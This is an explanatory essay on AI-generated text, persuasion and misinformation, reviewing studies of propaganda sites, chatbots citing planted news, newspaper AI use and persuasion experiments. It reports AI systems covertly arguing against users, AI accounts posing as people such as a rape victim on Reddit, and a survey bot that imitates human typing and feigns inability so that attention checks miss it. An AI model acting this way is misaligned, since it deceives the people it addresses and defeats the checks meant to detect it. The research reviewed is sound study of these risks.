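The site's range of subjects also seems to have widened. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each article divides among 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that division, which is higher when an article spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an imperfect measure of the site's range, because a site that covered all 28 topics in separate articles would still score close to zero. The change in sources is more convincing evidence. The site had depended on a few sources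 that already had the slant it wanted, but with AI it could take articles from mainstream outlets and Russian-language media and add that slant. Crime and guns also became more prominent, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults, using ten articles from each period. Articles from both periods moved readers towards the author's position. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way. With so few articles, the test could have missed a modest decline. The results still suggest that the operators more than doubled their output without a large loss of quality, although Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else about the operation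 changed at the same time.

Publishing more articles does not necessarily attract more readers. CyberScoop reports that analysts at the security firm Recorded Future found that social media posts of articles from another Russian campaign, Doppelganger, got a handful of views each at most. The yacht story spread because real people with large audiences repeated it.

### How chatbots pass planted stories on

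Chatbots can now do some of that repeating, since many of them base an answer on a few web pages that match the question. A planted page has a lot of competition on a subject that hundreds of outlets cover, but it may be one of the few matches when the subject is obscure.

American congressional races seem to offer such gaps. In October 2026 the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and about half of its answers (19) cited a network of sites posing as local news. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the example of the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about one Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put that candidate first and linked to the Beacon. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. AI-generated text makes this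 tactic easy to repeat in every district, though a person could easily write 16 articles by hand. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem by choosing sources more carefully.

NewsGuard has tested whether chatbots repeat false news stories. In 2024 it asked ten chatbots 57 questions each about 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 sites, many of which carried AI-generated articles. Of the 570 answers, 152 (27%) repeated the false story as fact and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The chatbots debunked the story in 245 answers and declined to respond in 144. In a 2026 NewsGuard test, Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, repeated falsehoods half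 the time when asked about state-sponsored disinformation on the Iran war.

The two results don't show a trend, because the stories and chatbots differed between them. They also don't measure how often ordinary users encounter planted stories, since NewsGuard chose its questions to bring those stories up. NPR's question about affordability is closer to what a voter might ask.

### AI in established newspapers

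For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed text.

At newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000, the detector flagged 9.3% of articles, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. The median share per newspaper was closer, at 2.9% for small papers and 1.75% for large ones, because a minority of heavy users raised the average for small papers to 8.5%. The comparison includes only 24 large papers, and about half of all the newspapers had no circulation data.

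Rates vary widely by owner, subject and language. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own many local papers, both had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. The detector flagged 27.7% of weather articles but only about 5% of those on crime and justice. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. Machine translation does not seem to explain that figure, because when the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, the detector usually became less likely to flag them.

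At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, most of the AI text was on the opinion pages. In the summer of 2025 the detector flagged 4.6% of their opinion articles, up from 0.1% in 2022, and 0.7% of their news articles. It classified most of the flagged pieces as mixed. Guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists accounted for much of the rise in opinion articles, while regular columnists hardly used AI. Stanley Druckenmiller's article in the *Journal* fits this pattern.

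### Errors and disclosure

The researchers also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand for false or invented claims. They found at least one in 41% of the AI-generated articles and in 5% of the human-written ones. One AI-generated article said that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme (the real figure is 19%). Another, in the Florida paper *Suncoast News*, quoted speakers at a Board of Commissioners meeting, but most of the quotations were paraphrases rather than the words in the transcript. A Kentucky paper's article about its own history said the paper came out in print five days a week, when it came out on two.

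If these rates hold for the whole collection, AI-generated articles were about 5% of the total but about a third of those with errors, excluding mixed articles. This is a much stronger sign of harm than Dolezal and colleagues found on the wider web, where their fact-checking was too limited to detect a moderate rise in errors.

The cause of this difference is less certain. A newspaper without an editor to check quotations might also print more mistakes by human writers, and the study didn't compare AI-generated and human-written articles from the same newsrooms. The articles date from mid-2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Still, the difference between 41% and 5% is too large for weak editing alone to explain.

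Readers rarely learn that AI was involved. Russell and colleagues looked at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that prohibited it, and 186 had none. The researchers also followed ten experienced reporters who had several flagged articles each, none of whom disclosed using AI to readers. The share of their work that the detector flagged rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, and reached 90% for the most prolific of them.

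False positives can explain very little of this. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero, a rival detector, checked 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and classified 108 as human-written. Even if GPTZero was right about all 108, the AI-generated share would fall only from 5.2% to about 4.1%. People from Pangram's company helped write the study, so it is useful that an outside detector agreed on most articles.

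But a detector cannot show what a writer used AI for. A mixed article might contain a paragraph that a model invented, or one that the reporter wrote and then tidied up with a model. It may also quote AI text from officials and companies, who use AI for the statements they send to newspapers. For example, Pangram rated a *Calexico Chronicle* article as human-written but a quotation in it as AI-generated. A detector also cannot show whether anybody attended the meeting or made the phone call. Among flagged articles with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76% had at least one that appeared to be human-written, so many of these articles probably use real source material.

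### What local readers gain and lose

Many American towns have no local newspaper, or one with too few staff to cover the council, the courts and the schools. AI could help small papers produce weather reports from official data at almost no cost and offer Spanish editions without a Spanish-speaking writer. Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites, uses AI for about four-fifths of its weather reports and discloses this for some of them. Errors in a forecast are easy to spot because the official data are public.

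A model can also turn the recording of a council meeting into an article when no reporter could attend. If the alternative is no article, even a flawed one may be worth having if someone checks it against the recording. The reworded quotations in the *Suncoast News* article show what can happen without that check. The researchers caught them because the event had a public transcript, but most local reporting has none. If a paper misquotes a resident about a polluted well, only the resident may know, and in a town with one newspaper no competitor will print a correction.

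Russell and colleagues measured how much AI text newspapers publish, but not whether the papers that use it cover more meetings or places than before, so the size of the gain in coverage is unknown. AI mainly reduces the cost of writing, while local papers are short of reporters. Publishers could improve coverage by spending the savings on reporting. If they cut reporters instead, they will still have just as many articles, and readers may not notice for some time that no one is reporting from the town hall.

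## Effects on what readers believe

An invented quotation in a local paper or a planted story on a fake news site misleads only people who read and believe it. In experiments, AI-written messages change opinions about as much as human-written ones do, usually by a few points on a 100-point scale. But the participants were paid to read the messages, while most AI-written text has to compete for readers. There is little evidence so far that a greater volume of AI-written text changes many people's opinions.

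### From production to action

A text can affect a public decision only if someone produces it, a platform or search engine distributes it, people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those act on it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use a shorter version of this chain from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. They point out that research on AI persuasion has mostly measured acceptance and ignored how hard it is to reach people.

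Suppose a propagandist wants to win votes. Let *R* be the number of political articles that a population reads in a month, counting each reading separately, and *m* the share of those readings that go to the propagandist's articles. Let *b* be the share of these readings that change someone's mind, and *a* the share of changed minds that lead to a different vote. The number of votes gained is

*R* × *m* × *b* × *a*.

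If a propagandist's articles get 1% of 10 million readings, each of those readings has a 2% chance of changing a mind, and each changed mind has a 10% chance of changing a vote, the propagandist gains 200 votes. Publishing ten times as many articles does not increase the gain if search engines and feeds still give them 1% of readings, because each article then gets a tenth of the readers.

Publishing more articles helps a propagandist only if it raises *m*. If a feed picked at random from everything published, a propagandist who started with 1% of the supply and published ten times as many articles would get about 9% of the readings and 1,800 votes. Real feeds don't pick at random, but people can manipulate them. The French content farms that published several versions of the same story were trying to raise their share this way.

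Chen and colleagues measured how much it costs to get people's attention by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Each conversation cost about $3.63 in advertising and five cents in computing. A second campaign offered $1 for taking part, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

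By one estimate, a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot works as well in the real world as in an experiment, but that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

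### What a single message does

In the experiments most relevant to mass text, each participant reads one message and then gives an opinion. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics as six articles from real covert foreign propaganda campaigns. Americans who read the AI versions agreed with the propagandists' claims nearly as often as those who read the originals, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024). The AI versions could be as persuasive as the originals when a person edited the instructions to the model or discarded its weaker articles.

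*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and support for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. Messages by ordinary people raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points respectively, which was not significantly different from the effect of the AI messages. In the assault weapons experiment, 94% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

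Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive political messages in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They showed 25,982 American adults messages of 150 to 250 words by 24 models of very different sizes. On average, a message moved opinion by 5.8 points. In the main analysis, each doubling of a model's size added about 0.9 points, so going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) helped as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion. A curve that fitted the data better flattened even faster. On that curve, a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would be only 1.25 points more persuasive.

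This may be because the smaller models' main weakness was writing incoherently or off topic. The best models of early 2024 already had perfect scores on both measures, so they had no room to improve on either. However, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), the preprint of the study, warns that nobody had trained these models to persuade, and that such training might raise the ceiling.

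A later experiment in Britain, described below, included single messages written by GPT-4o and the newer, larger GPT-4.5. Its results imply that both moved opinion by about 7 points. This is consistent with a ceiling, though the comparison is rough because the people and issues were different.

People may also find it slightly harder to recognise that a text is false when AI wrote it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They scored 0.92 on false tweets written by humans and 0.89 on those written by GPT-3. This difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much for any one reader.

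### Conversations are more persuasive

The largest effects come from experiments in which people argue with a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its message. Models persuaded best when instructed to use plenty of facts and evidence. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

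Newer models are even more persuasive. Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements. On one immigration policy, chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, far more than fit into a video of 30 to 60 seconds, so the comparison reflects quantity as well as quality.

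Models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

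Conversations can affect what people do as well as what they think. In another of these experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a control group, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

These results don't carry over directly to articles and posts. The debate participants had agreed to talk and stayed for a median of 14 minutes, while someone scrolling through the news can leave after the headline. A chatbot can also respond to the objections a reader actually raises, which an article's writer can only anticipate. The AI's advantage over the debaters also seems to come from giving one person a lot of information at once. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. When a thousand articles each reach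 a different person, none of those people gets that much information at once.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The conversation studies also don't show that mass text is harmless. Chen and colleagues mention in both of their papers that flooding social media with AI text could work at a larger scale or a lower cost, but they didn't test it in either.

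### Repetition and lasting effects

One reason to worry about the volume of AI-generated text is that people may come to believe a claim if they see it often enough. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app, which 3,160 participants used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

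The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, the campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the campaign's effect was building up.

Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app in the last three weeks. If the whole effect came from that 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So how rarely the subject came up explains only part of the gap, and passing mentions must also persuade less than a sustained argument.

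Instructing a chatbot to favour one view can shift users' opinions towards it. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it, and participants' opinions of social media became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations.

Still, the covert group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. Someone whose feed repeats a claim every day sees it far more often. The best evidence on such heavy exposure comes from ordinary political advertising. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an experiment that exposed 1.7 million persuadable American voters to an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe claims they have heard before, but this effect disappears when they distrust the source. Voters know that campaigns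 advertise to win their votes. They may be less guarded when they read a fake local newspaper, so the advertising experiment is less reassuring than its size suggests.

Most of the effects that researchers have followed up faded within weeks or months.

| Study | What people did | Time to follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Discussed social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it | 3 weeks | 60% |
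| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Discussed British political issues with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Discussed British political issues with various models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these studies, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders became undetectable. The increase in donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later. All these results come from conversations, but there is no obvious reason why the effect of a single article, which is weaker to begin with, should last longer.

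### Is the threat overblown?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued early on that people were worrying too much about AI misinformation. It questioned the common assumptions that more misinformation means people will consume more of it, that better-made misinformation will persuade more people, and that personalised misinformation will be harder to resist.

They argue that producing more false stories changes little, because demand limits consumption and people who want such stories can already get as many as they like. False stories were abundant and free before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user consumed very few. Most were consumed by a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, who went looking for them. Similarly, conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones.

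The French audience figures for AI content farms mostly support this argument, since people spent very little time on them. But the figures also show that most readers didn't seek out these sites. Google Discover put the articles in their feeds, which weakens the argument. Demand also does little to protect people on obscure subjects, where a search may turn up few other sources. In their later essay, Simon and Altay accept that AI text could have a stronger effect there. The fake local news sites that ChatGPT cited in NPR's test are an example, though NPR did not measure whether they changed any votes.

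A more serious problem is that the argument relies on trusted news organisations. Simon, Altay and Mercier expected publishers' own controls to keep most AI errors out of the news, though they acknowledged that some publishers might not set them up. In 2025, Simon and Altay wrote that mainstream outlets in Western democracies had been generally transparent and responsible in their use of AI. This is hard to accept for the local press, because Russell and colleagues found frequent errors and rare disclosure in American newspapers. Even people who don't seek out misinformation can read a wrong figure in the paper they have always bought. Most such errors are probably too mundane to swing an election, but they still leave readers knowing less about their town.

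On quality, the three argue that producers of misinformation could already make it look more professional and often don't bother. A photo with a false caption is enough if it supports a story people want to believe. Most people also get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved version. Since people consume far more reliable content than misinformation, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to offset the difference.

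That threshold is too high to be a useful test of harm. If one story in 50 is false and the share rises to one in 25, reliable stories still outnumber false ones by 24 to 1, but readers see twice as many false stories. The experiments on single messages support the argument better, because they show AI matching human writers without clearly beating them. Likewise, the Russian site DCWeekly published more after it adopted AI, but its articles did not become more persuasive. In conversation, however, AI has improved a lot since 2023, and the claim that it adds little no longer holds.

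The evidence on personalisation has held up best. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each reader and found that the tailored messages were, on average, no more persuasive than generic ones. In the British experiments with 76,977 people, personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Simon, Altay and Mercier did not consider chatbots that build a relationship with someone before misleading them, which they regarded as speculative at the time. Velez and colleagues' participants came to trust their chatbot slightly more over the first four weeks, but its covert arguments still had little effect. This offers some reassurance, although people are hardly likely to form a close relationship with a general-purpose assistant in four weeks.

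Elections are the most visible test. In 2023 and 2024, nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections, and many observers predicted disaster. Simon and Altay conclude that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, greatly outweighed AI. They are probably right that AI had no dramatic effect, since one would have been hard to miss. But a review after the fact can't rule out a shift of half a percentage point, which can decide a close race. Field experiments on campaigning suggest, though, that even small shifts are hard to achieve. A meta-analysis of 40 such experiments, cited by Simon and Altay, estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in US general elections.

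Simon, Altay and Mercier's case is strongest for wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, where most of the evidence comes from. They say they can't exclude larger effects elsewhere.

### When AI text corrects false beliefs

The same abilities can make people better informed. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation about basic income in their own study. In other experiments, conversations with AI reduced people's worries about the HPV vaccine. These conversations seem to work because the model can respond to the specific evidence a person finds convincing, which a general leaflet can't do.

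Written corrections can help too. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. In the second, people relied less on a misleading AI-written article in their reasoning after they read a rebuttal of its content. A general warning beforehand about AI-generated information made people trust such information less but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

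Evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive when what it says is true. Simon and Altay see some signs that it is. In one of the conspiracy experiments, the model reduced belief in false conspiracies but not in real ones, such as the CIA's covert MK Ultra programme. Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked the claims that AI and human persuaders had made, accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants also had almost no sense of when they were being misled, as the share of false claims in a conversation was nearly unrelated to how strongly they felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These results suggest that a model told to spread a falsehood could be about as persuasive as one told to correct it.

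Corrections also have to reach people. Many conspiracy theorists already reject Wikipedia as biased, and Simon and Altay expect them to treat chatbots the same way. The best opportunity to correct someone may come when they ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true, because they are already paying attention and want an answer. But in NewsGuard's 2024 test, chatbots debunked the false story in fewer than half of their answers.

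## Loss of independent opinions and false consensus

Groups often judge better than their members because individual mistakes cancel out, but this stops working when people all make the same mistake. A message that shifts each reader's opinion only slightly can therefore still matter if it shifts everyone's in the same direction. AI-generated text could cause shared mistakes because people who write with the same few models may drift towards the same views, and because a single operator can use a model to pose as many people.

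### Why a crowd needs independence

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose 101 people vote on a question of fact, such as whether a bridge is safe, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because it fails only when at least 51 people are wrong. If they all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

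Most real groups are somewhere in between. Let *n* be the number of people and *r* the average correlation between two people's opinions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. Averaging more opinions reduces chance errors, but less so when the opinions are correlated. The average of *n* correlated opinions is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

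independent ones. For 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.1, this effective number of opinions is about 10. Asking more people hardly helps, because the effective number can't rise above 1/*r*. A million people with the same correlation still provide only about 10 independent opinions.

For accuracy, the correlation that matters is between people's errors. Passengers who consult the same accurate timetable agree with each other and are right. If all 101 voters copied a source that was right 99% of the time, they would do slightly better than by judging independently. But whenever the source was wrong, no one would disagree and give the others a reason to check. Questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, raise a different concern, because an official who receives a thousand letters written with the same model may learn more about the model's tendencies than about the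 senders' views.

### Writing with the same few models

An AI assistant can influence people's opinions while it helps them write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which some people wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured it. Afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, whereas people without a biased assistant were fairly evenly divided.

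*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 2,582 people. In the first experiment, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it, which they could accept with the tab key. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, or twice the average effect of a single message in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of model size. The suggestions also shifted views more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so the act of writing seems to play a part. But views shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of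 the suggestions.

The second experiment covered four other topics, including fracking and voting rights for felons, and recorded participants' views weeks beforehand. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

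These experiments show what a biased assistant could do, but the researchers told the models to take sides and measured opinions right after the writing task. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot campaign had almost no effect over eight weeks, so the shift in opinions may not last or build up.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied models that had not been told to take sides. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who used the model heavily. Part of this difference may come from who chose to use it heavily, since people without a strong opinion have less reason to write the essay themselves.

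A second test avoided this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked three models to revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays' meaning in various directions. The models made larger changes and all pushed the essays in a similar direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude Haiku model, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite. All three models were small and cheap, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better.

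Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for a major AI conference in 2026. Models had written or heavily edited 21% of them. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Conferences collect several reviews of each paper to get several opinions, but two reviews by the same model may provide little more than one opinion.

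The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the petition website Change.org. In 2023 it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool for drafting petitions, eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia to estimate what would have happened without the tool. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to it. The average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%, from a base of 0.240 on a scale from −1 to 1. The typical petition also became about 50% longer, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had dominated. Independent raters thought the new petitions were better written and more persuasive, but the petitions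 were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

This is strong evidence that a shared assistant makes texts more alike, but weaker evidence that it does the same to opinions, because people still chose their own causes. Change.org's tool also used one model with one set of instructions, so it probably made texts more uniform than the mix of chatbots people use elsewhere would. On the wider web, pages with AI text are only slightly more similar to each other in meaning than other pages are.

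A mixture of chatbots protects variety only if the chatbots differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of its main results and found them weaker than reported. In the best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time supposedly kept returning to two ideas, but their answers did not fall into two groups. *Artificial Hivemind* also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they don't settle whether the hivemind is real. They also found that different prompts reliably make a model's answers more varied, but most people who want help with a letter have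 no reason to ask for variety.

### One operator posing as a crowd

A false consensus can also form without anyone changing their mind. If one operator controls 1,000 accounts, their opinions are perfectly correlated and amount to one independent opinion, but a reader who takes the accounts for separate people counts 1,000. Fake accounts can also make a majority vote less reliable. In Condorcet's model, a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time, but adding 20 accounts that always choose the wrong answer lowers that to about 51%.

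Platforms have usually caught astroturfing by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that AI will remove this clue. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could join many communities and express the same view in each community's own language. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so real members might adopt the view and spread it themselves.

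The actual operations that Schroeder and colleagues describe are simpler than this. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a network of Twitter accounts, mostly by hand. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Deepfakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of web addresses that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

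The remaining claims by Schroeder and colleagues are forecasts. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations of a message and stay in a community long enough to change its norms. They also expect swarms to drive people out of public life through harassment that looks spontaneous. They present these harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and do little to check where content comes from.

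*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms, whose AI agents adapt and coordinate with some autonomy, from groups of AI personas that people still largely direct. By this standard, the Russian site DCWeekly was a human-led campaign that used AI as a tool. A campaign that depends on human staff can grow only as fast as they can manage it. A swarm would remove that limit, but its accounts would still have to compete for people's attention, which the Internet Research Agency mostly failed to get.

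### The Zurich experiment

AI accounts have already passed as members of a real community. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three groups. In the first, models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best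 in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after about 15 minutes, once a researcher had checked it for harmful content.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

According to the researchers, no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments.

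The comparison with human users gives the AI accounts an advantage, because they posted the best of 16 attempts while the human figure includes every hasty reply. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that were not later deleted, and these may not be typical. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy in a forum where people have asked for counterarguments, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The experiment tested how well AI arguments persuade, so it can't show whether a group of fake accounts that agree with each other would create a false consensus. It does show that fake members can go unnoticed for months in a forum full of attentive readers.

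The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists their objections. The users had not consented, the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and the accounts had posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose.

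The researchers apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify not disclosing. The first point is plausible, but the moderators had helped other researchers and this team never asked them. The invented identities are also hard to defend. A reader who weighs an argument about sexual violence differently because it comes from a survivor is relying on testimony, which in this case was false.

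The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports, and the company considered legal action. The researchers then said they would not publish the results and had stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

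Such infiltration was probably not yet common at the time. La Cava and colleagues found that up to the end of 2024, discussion forums, a category that included r/changemyview, consistently had less AI text than other kinds of Reddit community. However, their strict cut-off probably missed a lot of AI text.

### Fake respondents in opinion polls

AI can sign up for the paid survey panels from which many online polls recruit. This can weaken the advantage that polls are supposed to have over comment threads as a guide to public opinion, which is that the pollster chooses whom to ask.

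Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program gives the model an invented age, income, education and party, along with its earlier answers. It then imitates human reading times and types answers letter by letter, with typos. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots. It also refused almost all the tasks that few people could do, such as reciting the US Constitution, where success would have suggested that it wasn't human.

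Adding one instruction to favour the Republicans raised the model's support for a Republican presidential candidate from 38% to 97%, while the party membership it reported hardly changed. Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US election, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led.

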